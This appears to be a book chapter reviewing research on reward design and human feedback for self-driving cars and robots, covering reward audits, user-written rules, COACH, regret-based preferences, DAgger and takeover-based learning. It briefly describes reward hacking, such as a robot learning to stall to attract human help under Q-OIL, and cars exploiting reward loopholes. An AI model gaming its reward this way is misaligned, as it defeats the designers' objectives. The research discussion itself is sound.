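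In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues audited the reward functions in 19 papers that used reinforcement learning to train driving policies. Two of the five authors, Knox and Stone, had developed TAMER. The team took all the papers on the subject they could find from leading robotics and machine-learning venues, thirteen in total, and six more from venues that focus more on driving. They picked ten papers arbitrarily for closer study and wrote to the researchers for missing details. The audit covers research papers, mostly on simulated cars, so it doesn't show how companies train the vehicles they put on public roads.

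The audit used eight checks:

| Check | Question for the designer | Result in the driving papers |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Does the reward pay for habits that usually help, instead of for results? | 13 of 19 clearly had such rewards, and 2 more arguably did |
| Order of preference | Does it rank two drives the way nearly everybody would? | 7 of 9 scored a crash above staying parked |
| Tolerance of risk | How often may the car crash before parking scores higher? | None of 9 required safer driving than a drunk teenager's |
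| Loopholes | Do trained cars show a bad habit that the reward encourages? | One mild case, none catastrophic |
| Missing attributes | Does it leave out a result that people care about? | No count |
| Redundant attributes | Does it count the same result twice? | No count |
| Trial and error | Did the designers tune it by watching trained cars? | All 8 teams that described their process |
| Incomplete description | Could a reader reconstruct the whole problem from the paper? | Only 1 of 10 papers gave every detail |

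A failure on any of the first four checks means the reward function is flawed. Knox and colleagues treat a failure on the other four as a warning.

Some of the papers used reward shaping, which adds rewards and penalties along the way, to discourage the car from changing lanes, straying from the centre of its lane or turning the steering wheel. These penalties are sensible most of the time, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages the car from moving over when a pedestrian at the roadside behaves unpredictably.

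Some forms of shaping provably leave the best policy unchanged, but they require the designer to write down the true reward separately. Eight of the ten closely studied papers used shaping, and none described doing this. Only one discussed the harm shaping did, noting that its racing car failed to take the best line partly because the car always tried to stay in the middle of the track.

### How often a car may crash

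For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. They assumed that everyone with a stake would prefer the parked car. They could estimate how nine of the ten reward functions scored both outcomes, and seven of the nine scored the crash higher. One of the seven came from a racing video game, where crashing matters less.

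The usual reason is that the reward for moving is much larger than the penalty for crashing. In a paper on driving through a simulated roundabout, the car earned up to 5 points for speed every tenth of a second and lost 10 points for a collision, so it could make up for a crash with about a fifth of a second of driving. In the reward function published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, each metre of progress earned 1 point and total collision damage subtracted 0.00002 points. A crash reduced the car's reward mainly by ending the episode, which left it with no points for the rest of the route.

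The other two reward functions did score parking above a guaranteed crash. The third check measures how likely a crash has to be before parking scores higher than driving. One of these reward functions comes from a 2018 paper by Isele and colleagues on crossing road junctions. Their car loses 0.01 points every 0.2 seconds, loses 10 for a collision and gains 1 for getting across. Knox and colleagues assume the crossing is about 20 metres long and takes 4 seconds, and that the attempt ends after 20 seconds if the car hasn't moved.

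| Outcome | Points lost to time | Other points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosses safely in 4 seconds | −0.2 | +1 | 0.8 |
| Crashes halfway, after 2 seconds | −0.1 | −10 | −10.1 |
| Stays parked for 20 seconds | −1.0 | 0 | −1.0 |

Let p be the probability that a crossing succeeds. Driving and staying parked have the same average score when

−1.0 = 0.8p − 10.1(1 − p)

This gives p = 9.1/10.9, or about 0.835, which means roughly five safe crossings for every crash. Five crossings of 20 metres and one that ends halfway add up to about 111 metres. Any car that travels further than that between crashes therefore scores better, on average, than one that never moves.

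The other reward function is from LeTS-Drive, a system for driving through crowds. It reaches the same point at about 1 km per crash, which made it the strictest of the nine. For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how far American drivers travel between police-recorded crashes. Even under the LeTS-Drive reward function, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as a drunk driver aged 16 or 17 and still count as acceptable. Their figure for the drunk teenager is rough, since they got it by multiplying the ordinary risk at that age by 37. These ratios imply about 2,000 km per crash for the drunk teenager and about 75,000 km for a sober one. To match even the drunk teenager, Isele and colleagues would have needed a collision penalty of about 180,000 points instead of 10.

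The estimates depend on assumptions about distance, speed and time. They also leave out discounting, which gives later rewards less weight. Applying the junction paper's own discount factor at every time step would only change 111 metres to about 145. The time limit has a larger effect. At junctions where something blocks the car's view, Isele and colleagues allowed 60 seconds instead of 20. Waiting out the full time there loses 3 points, and if the other figures stay the same, the reward allows a crash every 47 metres. It therefore allows more crashes at the junctions where the car can see less. A designer could easily overlook this, because a time limit looks like a minor detail of the training set-up.

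Designers have a practical reason to choose a small penalty for crashes. A car crashes constantly at the start of training, and if the penalty is too large, it may learn not to move. Knox and colleagues reply that a designer can start from a policy that already drives fairly well, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the car improves. This is convincing in principle, since the importance of avoiding a crash doesn't depend on how well the car currently drives. But they left it to later research to show that cars can learn well this way.

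The designers didn't need to consult passengers to know that parking is better than crashing, and they could have found the problem with a short calculation. Distance from the users therefore doesn't explain these failures. The audit is better evidence that skilled people publish formulas without working out what they imply.

### Tuning by trial and error

Eight research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their reward functions, and all eight had used trial and error. They wrote a weighted sum of several terms, trained a car on it, watched the car drive, and changed the weights or the terms until they were satisfied.

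A designer who works this way sees only how one learning algorithm behaves in one simulator, often after a short training run. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers then train the final version for longer than the versions they watched. The reward could therefore encourage behaviour that never appeared during tuning. Fitting the reward to one algorithm also makes comparisons with others unfair. Suppose an algorithm is slow to discover turning, and the designer adds a small bonus for moving the steering wheel. A better algorithm wouldn't need the bonus and might learn to collect it by weaving down a straight road.

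Knox and colleagues gave reasons for concern about the practice but did not measure how much harm it does. It probably also prevents some harm. They found no catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers, such as one that would let a car collect rewards for progress by driving in circles, and they think the designers probably noticed and fixed such behaviour while tuning.

They also consider trial and error legitimate in two situations. A designer may use it to tune shaping rewards that she keeps separate from the true objective. She may also change the objective itself if watching the system has changed her understanding of what the task requires. The second situation covers a lot of useful feedback, since people often discover what they want by seeing something they don't want. But a designer who changes a weight may not know whether she has learned something about the task or is compensating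 for a weak algorithm.

Inverse reward design, one of several methods that Knox and colleagues list for learning a reward function, uses as data the rewards that designers tuned by trial and error in several versions of a task. Learned rewards still need checking, because nobody has the true objective to compare them with, so Knox and colleagues recommend applying the same eight checks to them.

The crash calculation would also work on a reward model trained on human comparisons, because p depends only on the relative sizes of the gaps between scores. But it would be a demanding test, since comparisons don't record how much worse a crash is than staying parked.

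All of these checks require a full description of the problem, and nine of the ten papers lacked one. Knox and colleagues ask researchers to publish the reward function, the discount factor, the conditions that end an episode and the length of a time step, along with the reasons for choosing them. In the junction example, changing the time limit alone more than doubles the crash rate acceptable under the reward, and a reader who knew only the penalties could not see this.

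### What designers don't know about passengers

Other problems in the audit do depend on the user. Suppose a designer rewards a car for the fraction of the route it completes. One service always drops passengers off halfway. Another completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Both complete 50% of the route on average, so they earn the same reward, but Knox and colleagues would certainly choose the second for their own commutes.

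Subtracting points for stopping halfway would help, but the right number depends on why the passenger is traveling. A passenger on the way to a pharmacy for urgent medicine loses much more from an unfinished trip than one who wants a snack. The designer can't know the reason in advance, and the car usually has no information about it. The same kind of hidden context distorts pooled comparisons, but here it affects a hand-written formula. Knox and colleagues suggest letting passengers tell the car when a trip is especially important.

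Comfort is also difficult to judge from a simulator. A driver who brakes late may be safe but still frighten a passenger who, for a moment, can't tell whether the driver has seen the obstacle. A record of speeds and distances doesn't include that fear. Asking passengers to rate every ride would capture some of it, but their ratings would be somewhat biased and they may find the questions intrusive. Knox and colleagues suggest that whether passengers choose the service again might be better evidence.

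Later research had many of the same gaps. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, listed nine driving papers whose reward functions left out comfort. Two others penalised hard braking, which is uncomfortable but sometimes necessary to prevent a collision. Papers that rewarded a target speed often based it on the speed limit, regardless of traffic or weather. The simplest safety terms gave the same penalty for a gentle bump as for hitting a pedestrian at high speed. None of the papers adapted its reward function to the driving context.

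Abouelazm and colleagues also repeat the finding that a car may do better by hitting an obstacle than by waiting behind it. Their review isn't fully independent of the earlier audit because it includes several of the same papers, including those on CARLA, LeTS-Drive and road junctions. But it also covers research published up to 2023, and some of the newer papers have the same omissions.

Abouelazm and colleagues propose rulebooks as an alternative to weighted sums. In a rulebook, designers rank rules by priority. If avoiding collisions ranks above saving time, no amount of saved time can make up for a crash. This would prevent the mistake in the CARLA reward without anyone having to find the right penalty. Someone would still have to decide how to rank a passenger's urgent errand against a cyclist's comfort, and whose view of that ranking counts.

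They found no established way to validate a driving reward apart from the eight manual checks, and they doubt that people can carry out all eight in a domain as complex as driving. Looking for loopholes, for example, requires examining how a trained car behaves in a very large number of situations. They suggest starting with software that automatically generates dangerous scenarios. Such software could expose a car that crashes, but not a passenger's reasons for disliking a ride.

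### A professional who teaches the robot on site

Participatory design involves the people who will use a technology, or be affected by it, in designing it. Winkle, Senft and Lemaignan write in *LEADOR* that robotics projects usually stop doing this too early. Researchers hold workshops with therapists or teachers, and then engineers turn the advice into code on their own. Much of the advice is hard to express as code, because a therapist responds from moment to moment to a particular client and often can't state the rules she follows.

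In a method published in 2021, a professional teaches a robot while it works with real clients. The robot suggests an action, such as praising someone, and the professional accepts or rejects it. The professional can also choose an action directly. A learning algorithm links these decisions to what was happening at the time, and the professional decides when the robot is ready to work alone.

The method grew out of two earlier studies. In one, a fitness instructor helped design a robot that coached people through Couch to 5K, a running programme from Britain's National Health Service. He spent about 12.5 hours on the design over six sessions, helped choose the information the robot would use, and supplied everything it said. Ten people then trained with the robot in a university gym over 9 to 12 weeks. The instructor taught the robot during 151 of the 232 training sessions. It ran on its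 own for 32 sessions, and for the other 49 it followed rules the researchers had prepared with expert advice.

Winkle and colleagues report that the taught robot behaved better than the one that followed prepared rules. Both versions drew on expert knowledge, so the result suggests that a professional can convey more by reacting to real situations than by describing them beforehand. The comparison doesn't isolate that effect, though, because the taught version also learned from 151 sessions of data.

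Teaching on site also let the instructor respond to things nobody had planned for. As the runs became harder, he asked for a cool-down period at the end of each session. The researchers added one, and he taught the robot how to behave during it. In the other study, a psychologist taught a robot to help schoolchildren with a game about food chains. When she noticed that many children didn't know what a dragonfly eats, she began giving them more help with that part. The study had 75 children. She taught the robot while it worked with 25 of them, and the rest had either a passive robot or one that worked alone.

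Each robot learned from only one professional, who also judged the result. The exercisers and the children had no part in the design, which Winkle and colleagues acknowledge as a key limitation. The robots therefore learned what an instructor and a psychologist thought would be good for other people. That may be a reasonable basis for a fitness programme, but an exerciser who hates constant encouragement would have to rely on the instructor to notice.

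Both professionals were still rejecting many of the robots' suggestions at the end of the teaching period, yet they approved of the robots' behaviour once the robots worked alone. Winkle and colleagues wonder whether the professionals would have objected to the same actions without a button for rejecting them. The instructor remarked that the robot's suggestions might differ from his own without being wrong. Some of his rejections may have meant only that he would have done something else, and a system that treats every rejected suggestion as an error would learn to copy his habits along with his expertise.

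### Users who write rules and then see the cost

Users can also write the first version of the objective themselves. In *Improving User Specifications for Robot Behavior through Active Preference Learning*, Wilde, Blidaru and colleagues (2020) asked 31 people to set traffic rules for a transport robot that shared a simulated industrial facility with pedestrians and vehicles. The facility's layout was adapted from a real one. On a map, participants could draw one-way and two-way roads, zones with a speed limit and areas for the robot to avoid. They each drew between 10 and 38 rules, with an average of 21. When the robot obeyed all the rules, its trips took 81% longer on average than with no rules.

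The system then showed each participant up to 20 pairs of routes, along with how long each route took and which rules it broke. An algorithm chose the pairs to find routes that might save the most time. It assumed that obeying each rule was worth a certain number of seconds of delay to the participant. For example, one route might take 90 seconds and obey a speed limit, while another takes 60 seconds and ignores the limit but is otherwise the same. Choosing the faster route implies that obeying the limit is worth at most 30 seconds to the participant, and choosing the slower one implies that it is worth at least 30.

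All but one of the participants accepted at least one route that differed from their original rules. They chose the alternative in 44% of comparisons. By the end, the rules lengthened trips by 55%, down from 81%, which made the average trip about 14% shorter. The differences between participants also shrank, and those whose rules had caused the longest delays changed the most. Participants who imposed more constraints tended to accept more alternatives.

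Wilde and colleagues conclude that users often don't realise the drawbacks of their rules. The experiment supports this, because the same people wrote the rules and then chose to relax them. They learned about the task by watching the system, and changing an objective by trial and error makes the most sense when people learn this way.

The 14% figure is less impressive than it looks because the procedure started by treating every rule as binding and could only relax rules, so trips could become shorter but not longer. The robot's routes also became somewhat less predictable. Wilde and colleagues did not measure whether any of the broken rules would have prevented an accident. The screen showed participants how many seconds they would save by ignoring a rule, such as a speed limit, but they had to imagine the near miss that the rule might have prevented.

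The study also left out the people who would have to walk around the robot. Of the 31 participants, 24 belonged to the engineering faculty of one university, and Wilde and colleagues planned to recruit people who work in industrial facilities for later research. A warehouse worker might care more about a speed limit beside her own workbench than an engineering student would.

Choosing between two routes was also a limited way to give feedback. Almost half of the participants wanted to edit their rules during the comparisons, which the system didn't allow. Some rejected a route because it broke a major rule and a minor one together, and they couldn't explain that breaking the minor one would have been fine. Others disliked both routes but had to pick one. Four participants made choices that no set of penalties for breaking rules could explain.

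### What expert designers contribute

Users can't learn much about rare dangers from their own experience. By a standard statistical rule, a passenger who takes 300 trips of 10 km each without a crash can be 95% confident only that the car crashes less than once every 1,000 km. On the rough estimates above, it could still crash twice as often as a drunk teenager. Even if she honestly rated every trip highly, her ratings would give almost no information about safety.

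A company or regulator can combine records from many vehicles. California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report collisions and each time the autonomous mode switches off or a safety driver takes over. These records can lack context too. Knox and colleagues cite criticism that takeover counts don't account for how difficult the driving was or how serious an accident the driver prevented. Cautious safety drivers can also raise a car's takeover count and lower its collision count, so the two figures are more useful together.

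Knox and colleagues suggest that designers compare a small chance of disaster with an everyday inconvenience by expressing both in money, using figures that governments already rely on. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million, so removing a one-in-a-million risk of death is worth $11.60, which a designer can set against fuel and lost time. For other outcomes, designers would need to estimate what people are willing to pay. They could then add up the terms without inventing weights, but willingness to pay depends partly on how much money people have, so this method could favour richer passengers over poorer pedestrians.

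Another reason not to leave everything to users is that a self-driving car also affects pedestrians, cyclists, residents and people in other vehicles, who won't be asked to rate the ride. Passengers in a hurry might be happy with a car that passes very close to a cyclist. Somebody has to represent the people outside the car, and safety rules written by engineers and regulators are one way to do that.

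A shared facility also needs consistent rules, and 31 participants produced 31 different sets. Experience seemed to help. Ten participants in the traffic-rule study had used the system once before, and their first drafts varied less in how much they slowed the robot down. These drafts also changed less during the comparisons, and Wilde and colleagues think the returning participants had designed their rules more carefully. Wilde and colleagues did not assign people to the two groups at random, so the difference may have other causes. If experience is the cause, one earlier session was enough, which suggests that seeing the effects of rules may matter as much as professional training.

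Participants in the same study could relax the rules they had written, but they could not change the rules that the robot must avoid obstacles and never cross the assembly line. This gives users control over trade-offs they understand and protects them from hazards they may not foresee. It relies on designers to choose the right fixed rules, and the crash calculations are a reason to check their choices.

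## Experiments with people who teach and correct agents and robots

People who teach a robot or a simulated agent usually watch it act, so they know much more about the situation than a rater who reads a single reply. Their feedback is still easy to misread because its meaning depends on what the learner was doing before and what the teacher wants it to do next.

### Praise that depends on the learner

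In *Teachable Robots*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2008) had people with no special training teach a simulated robot to bake a cake. The teachers could reward or punish the robot, and its learning algorithm treated each signal as feedback on the action it had just taken. Many teachers also used rewards to point to the next step, for instance by rewarding a bowl that the robot hadn't picked up yet. The algorithm would then reinforce the robot's previous action, even if that action was a mistake. The teachers also praised more than they punished, and they changed their approach as they got to know the robot. The robot learned faster when people had a separate way to direct its attention.

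People can also praise or blame the same action depending on what came before it. Earlier studies had found that trainers give less feedback as a learner improves, but tiredness could explain that. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) ran a more direct test in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. They recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid online tasks, to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without stepping on green ones. Each participant learned that their dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at this and saw examples of all three. After every step, the participant gave a score from −50 to 50 on a slider with labels ranging from a mild electric shock to treats.

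The dog's behaviour was fixed in advance, so the feedback did not affect it. For two rounds it behaved as described. In the third round every dog took the "alright" route, a detour that avoided the green squares but was longer than necessary, so the first step of that round was the same for everyone.

| What the dog did in the first two rounds | Mean score for the first step of the detour | Median score |
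|---|---|---|
| Walked straight through the green squares ("bad") | +9.8 | +24 |
| Took the detour ("alright") | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Took the shortest safe route ("good") | −10.8 | −18 |

The scores for the previously bad dog differed significantly from those for each of the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other. A reward model that receives only the dog's position and step would treat this difference as disagreement among raters. If the groups were equal in size, it would learn a score of about −6 and discourage the detour, although the first group was using praise to get their dog off the green squares. The dog's history is a context hidden from the model, even though every teacher knew it.

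MacGlashan and colleagues don't report how many people took part. The participants had also read a description of their dog's ability, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the description from that of watching the dog. This may not matter much for a training method, since in both cases people judged the step against what they expected of that dog.

### Reading feedback as "better or worse than usual"

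Reinforcement learning already has a quantity that behaves like this. The advantage of an action a in a state s is

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where Q(s, a) is the total reward the learner can expect if it takes the action and then carries on as usual, and V(s) is what it can expect if it behaves as usual from the start. Suppose that walking through the green squares is worth 0, the detour 6 and the shortest safe route 10. For a dog that nearly always walks through the green, the detour has an advantage of about +6. For a dog that nearly always takes the shortest route, the advantage is about −4.

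MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm on this idea and called it COACH, for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. It treats the teacher's feedback f as an estimate of the advantage and changes the policy directly, without learning a reward model:

Δθ = α f ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Here θ is the set of adjustable numbers in the policy, α sets the size of each change, π(s, a) is the probability of the action, and ∇π(s, a) is the direction to move the numbers to make the action more likely. Dividing by π(s, a) compensates for common actions getting feedback more often than rare ones. For example, a policy with two actions might have a single number θ and give the first action a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−θ)). At θ = 0 both actions are equally likely. If the learner takes the first action and the teacher gives +1, then with α = 1 θ rises to 0.5 and the probability to about 62%. Feedback of zero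 changes nothing, so the teacher can stop praising an action once the learner takes it regularly.

If the feedback equals the advantage on average, the policy converges to a local optimum, where no small change would improve it. A teacher would have to look inside the learner to know its current policy exactly, so in practice the teacher estimates it by watching.

The dog experiment only partly fits this reading. A dog that has always taken the detour is doing what it usually does, so the advantage is zero, yet people gave it −18.3. They may have been judging it against the route they wanted, or losing patience. The mathematics still works if a teacher is harsher by the same amount on every action in a state, because that shift cancels out on average, but not if the harshness depends on the action for some unrelated reason.

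To try COACH on hardware, a co-author trained a small wheeled robot with a Nintendo Wii controller, giving feedback of +1, +4 or −1. The robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, and the program applied each signal to the action from about 0.2 seconds earlier to allow for human reaction time. The robot learned each of five behaviours, including following a ball and going back and forth between two objects, in under two minutes. TAMER, an older method that predicts the teacher's signal, learned the three simple behaviours but failed on the two that the trainer built up from parts.

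TAMER treats praise as a fixed quantity, which caused one of its failures. The trainer first taught the robot to stay put near the ball, using many rapid rewards that added up to a large number. When the robot later stayed put correctly, the trainer gave it a single reward, and it drove off because TAMER had lowered its estimate of the value of staying. Under COACH, any praise makes the action more likely. But the trainer had helped to design the algorithm and knew when to taper off the praise, so the test shows that COACH can work on a real robot but is much weaker evidence of how well it would work with ordinary owners.

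### Comparisons that follow regret

A similar problem affects comparisons between video clips. In the method of Christiano and colleagues, the score of a clip is the sum of the rewards the model assigns to its moments. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions*, argued that people judge clips by regret instead, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best available. In a predictable environment,

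regret = V\*(start) − (rewards during the clip + V\*(end)),

where V\* is the total reward that the best possible behaviour would earn from a given point.

Suppose a robot loses 1 point for every second it takes to reach a door that is 10 seconds away. In the first clip it walks towards the door for three seconds, and in the second it walks away for three seconds. Both clips have a total reward of −3, so a model based on summed reward predicts that people will be evenly split. The first clip ends 7 seconds from the door and has a regret of −10 − (−3 − 7) = 0. The second ends 13 seconds away and has a regret of 6. If people choose by regret with Bradley–Terry noise, more than 99% will prefer the first clip, as one would expect.

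Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues collected human preferences in a simulated delivery task and found that regret predicted these preferences better than summed reward did. They also proved that, with enough data, a method based on regret can recover a reward function that leads to the right behaviour in cases where a method based on summed reward cannot.

The choice of formula matters even when both formulas lead the robot to the door. If developers fit the summing formula to people who choose by regret, each second of walking towards the door scores 0 and each second of walking away scores −2. These scores measure progress towards the door's original position, so if somebody moved the door, a robot following them would still go to the old place. The true rule of 1 point per second would still apply after the move.

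Regret uses the best possible behaviour as its standard, while COACH uses the learner's current behaviour. For ratings, the dog experiment favours COACH's standard, because owners of bad dogs praised the detour even though it was never the best route. The standard matters less in comparisons. When two clips start in the same place, whatever the person expected of the learner there applies to both clips and cancels out.

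### Why the learner's own mistakes matter

Demonstrations raise a similar issue. A skilled person demonstrating a task encounters only the situations that skilled people get into. As soon as the robot makes a mistake, it will get into situations that nobody has shown it how to handle.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) calculated how many mistakes this can cause. Suppose a task has T steps, and a robot trained on demonstrations makes a mistake with probability ε at each step in familiar situations. Its first mistake may take it somewhere unfamiliar where, in the worst case, it gets every remaining step wrong. Each of the T steps therefore carries a risk ε of causing up to T mistakes, so the expected total can grow as T²ε. With 100 steps and an error rate of 1%, this upper limit is 100, or a mistake at every step. If every step after the first mistake did go wrong, the expected number would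 be about 37.

In their remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), the robot acts and the expert says what it should have done in each situation it reached. The developers add those answers to the training data, retrain the robot and repeat. If the robot now has an error rate of ε in the situations it actually gets into, the expected number of mistakes over the task is only Tε, which is 1 in this example.

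The argument assumes that the expert can give the right answer in any situation, however odd, that some policy the robot can learn comes within ε of those answers across all the accumulated data, and that there are enough rounds of collection. If the concern is the damage done instead of the number of mistakes, the limit becomes uTε, where u is the most damage one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert needs five steps to undo a mistake, u rises from 1 to 5. If the robot has dropped a glass, no later correction will help, and u can be so large that DAgger's advantage disappears.

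DAgger also requires people to specify the right movement for a robot arm without moving it, which they find awkward. A 2019 variant, HG-DAgger, therefore lets the operator take control whenever it seems necessary and has the robot imitate what the operator did. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation*, list records of failure and recovery like these among the robot data that remain scarce.

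*Training in Deployment* (Gu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested two parts of the argument with a two-armed robot on four tasks: inserting a screwdriver bit into a holder, folding a towel, hanging up a towel and packing a metal chain into a box. The researchers started with a policy trained on demonstrations and improved it in three ways. One version learned from additional demonstrations. Another learned from runs in which the original policy controlled the robot and an operator took over when necessary, with all the training done afterwards. The third, called TIDE, learned from the same kind of runs, but it trained while they were being collected, and the robot received an updated policy after every five successful episodes. Each version then attempted each task 20 times without help.

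Gu and colleagues matched the amount of data, and both versions that used takeovers made more progress on all four tasks than the one with extra demonstrations. This supports the central claim that people should correct a robot in situations it reaches by itself. The evidence for constantly updating the policy is weak, since TIDE completed at most two more attempts out of 20 than the version trained afterwards. The policy may not have changed enough in a session of less than an hour for the earlier data to become outdated. The practical benefit of constant updating was that the operator had an improved robot during the session instead of after it.

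In the screwdriver task, TIDE learned from about 22 minutes of successful runs, during which a person was in control for only 48 seconds. The system labels each stretch of movement as human or robot, trains on both, and sets the label to "human" when the robot works alone. It achieved 80% of the task's milestones, compared with 65% when Gu and colleagues removed the labels and 67.5% when they used only the human stretches during the session. An earlier system, Sirius, also used both kinds of data. According to Gu and colleagues, it weighted the data by an estimate of how much the human trusted the robot at each moment.

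TIDE keeps only episodes that end in success. The robot can learn from mistakes that the operator repaired, but it gets no data from those the operator couldn't repair, which are the cases where u is large.

### When people take over, and how well they do it

DAgger and HG-DAgger both treat the person as an expert. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Q-OIL* by recording eight people, all with some experience of controlling robots remotely, as they supervised a simulated robot arm through three tasks. The researchers trained a separate policy to a high standard and judged each movement by that policy's estimates of how many steps remained to the goal.

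Teegavarapu and colleagues found that the moments when people took over from a robot were distinguished by its lack of progress over the preceding steps. The robot's individual moves were about equally good whether or not somebody took over, although many simulated models of human supervisors assume that people take over when the robot makes a bad move. A rule based on stalled progress caught 61% of the moments when people were intervening, compared with 45% for a rule based on bad moves. However, only about one in six of the moments flagged by the stalled-progress rule was a real intervention, so people evidently let many stalls pass. The result may also partly reflect the study's protocol, which had participants step in when the robot was failing or making too little progress.

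The takeovers were often clumsy. On a scale where 1 means that a movement reached the goal in the fewest possible steps and 2 means that it took twice as many, demonstrations averaged 1.91 and takeovers 3.16. In 30% of takeovers, the robot ended up further from the goal than when the person took control. The person's movement was better than the robot's own in 52% to 70% of cases, depending on the participant and the task. Some of the difference came from strategy. For example, a person might grasp an object from the left while the robot was learning to grasp it from the right, and a robot that copies both may learn to hesitate between them.

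Humanoid robots are even harder to control. Researchers at XPENG Robotics and three universities studied this in *ROVE* (2026), using a robot that had to wipe handwriting off a whiteboard and put bread into a toaster. To take over, an operator in a motion-capture suit and a headset first had to match the robot's posture. Even skilled operators then hesitated, pulled the hand back or spent time getting used to the robot's position before they made any progress. When the researchers trained the robot to imitate everything the operators did, it performed worse than a robot trained without corrections, and it often hesitated too.

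### Learning from a takeover without copying it

Even if takeovers are imperfect demonstrations, a robot might learn from when they happen and roughly what they change. Singh, Caniot and colleagues (2026), in *When, Where, and What to Correct*, separate the two. They kept an existing policy fixed and trained a second program to add small adjustments to its movements. A gate, which is a classifier that predicts whether a person would step in, determines when the program makes adjustments.

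A gate trained on examples from the periods when people were correcting the robot opened in none of 10 runs in which the robot worked alone. During a correction the person has already moved the arm, so the gate had learned to recognise situations that arise only with human help. Singh and colleagues trained another gate on the five time steps just before each correction, while the robot was still in control, and this one opened in all 10 runs. However, in a test on the marker task it detected only 17 of the 36 occasions on which a person had begun a correction.

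The arm has seven joints, but two or three coordinated movements accounted for at least 96% of the size of people's corrections, so the robot tried only adjustments that used those movements. It then practised on its own and learned from whether it completed the task. The table shows how many of 12 attempts succeeded with the original policy, with a program that imitated the corrections, and with the full method, called ARC.

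| Task | Original policy | Imitating the corrections | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking trays | 7 | 3 | 12 |
| Putting a marker into a groove | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Stacking cups | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| All tasks (36 attempts) | 12 | 11 | 27 |

Imitating people's corrections was no better overall than leaving the robot alone. One reason may be that the imitated corrections were too large. In the same situations, a program restricted to the same directions of movement as ARC but trained to imitate people typically turned the most affected joint by 0.52 degrees, compared with 0.14 degrees for ARC. A person who sees a cup going astray may push it hard enough to knock over something else. But ARC also had two rounds of practice that the imitating program did not, so the table doesn't isolate the benefit of treating corrections differently. The individual results are also uncertain because there were only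 12 attempts per task. For 7 successes out of 12, the 95% confidence interval is about 32% to 81%.

Q-OIL treats a takeover as a hint about what is worth trying. The robot learns mainly from a reward for completing the task, with a small bonus for the person's movements. Reinforcement learning normally passes value back from rewards to the states that lead to them, so the bonus would make the moments before a takeover attractive. The robot would then learn to get stuck so that somebody comes to help, which is a form of reward hacking. Teegavarapu and colleagues prevent this by keeping two estimates of value, one that includes the bonus and guides the robot's choices, and one that leaves it out and passes value backwards. When they merged the two in simulation, performance fell as the bonus grew.

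When a two-armed robot had to put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack, Q-OIL succeeded in 50% of 30 attempts. A version that combined imitation of takeovers with ordinary reinforcement learning never succeeded, although it received 36 takeovers during training and Q-OIL received only 17. In a coffee-bean pouring task, Q-OIL succeeded in 70% of 10 attempts and the other version in 30%.

*ROVE* uses a learned estimate of progress to decide which movements to favour, whoever made them. The researchers place the penalty for the robot's failure at the end of the operator's hesitant phase, so that this phase isn't counted as part of the recovery. Moving the penalty to the start of the takeover, with other settings equal, lowered success on the whiteboard task from 65% to 50%, a difference of three attempts out of 20. Over three rounds of collecting data and training, success rose from 45%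 to 80% on the whiteboard task and from 57% to 87% on the toaster task.

The best-known recent system of this type is RECAP, a method that the robotics company Physical Intelligence published in late 2025. It starts with a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. A second model estimates whether each movement in the robot's past experience was better or worse than expected. The robot trains on all of this experience, including demonstrations, its own attempts and human corrections, with the estimates attached. When it is put to work, it is prompted to produce better-than-expected movements. RECAP thus calculates the advantage, whereas COACH takes it from the teacher. The robot's tasks included folding laundry, assembling boxes and making espresso. The company reported that on some of the hardest tasks, the method more than doubled the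 amount of work done in a given time and roughly halved the failure rate.

RECAP makes an exception for human corrections, which it labels as good without checking. The clumsy takeovers that Teegavarapu and colleagues recorded make this assumption questionable, though it may be safer with practised operators and simpler robot arms. *ROVE* did better on average than a version of RECAP that the ROVE researchers built for the same humanoid robot, but the two also differed in how they estimated progress.

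### Showing the operator what the robot is about to do

An operator can see the room but not the robot's plan. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, describe a system called PHIL that supplies this missing context. The operator wears a headset that draws the robot's next 1.5 seconds of planned movement in the air above the table, and can take control before the robot carries out a bad plan. During the takeover, the robot makes a new plan from its current position every half second. PHIL pairs each plan the operator did not accept with the movement the robot made instead, and trains the robot to prefer that movement.

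In the main result, PHIL raised average success over HG-DAgger from 44.0% to 70.3% with one type of policy, across four tasks and several amounts of initial training, and from 57.8% to 76.9% with another, across three of the tasks. PHIL's operators had the preview and its robot also learned from rejected plans, so Jiang and colleagues tested the combinations separately on the least-trained policies. The table shows the success rates averaged over the four tasks, with 25 attempts at each.

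| How the operator gave corrections | Robot imitated the corrections | Robot learned to prefer corrections to rejected plans |
|---|---|---|
| Without the preview | 37% | 31% |
| With the preview | 40% | 54% |
| Three episodes without it and two with it | 52% | 12% |

When the robot only imitated the corrections, the preview made little difference overall. It helped on two tasks, had no effect on one and made results slightly worse on the fourth. The extra context that the preview gave the operator helped much only when the learning method also used what the operator had rejected.

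The bottom row complicates this conclusion, because imitating a mixture of both kinds of correction worked almost as well as PHIL's best result, while PHIL's own method did far worse on the same mixture. A mixture may suit imitation because the robot sees both how to avoid trouble and how to get out of it. It is unclear why the mixture harmed PHIL's method so much, and a developer who planned to combine old correction data with new would need to find out.

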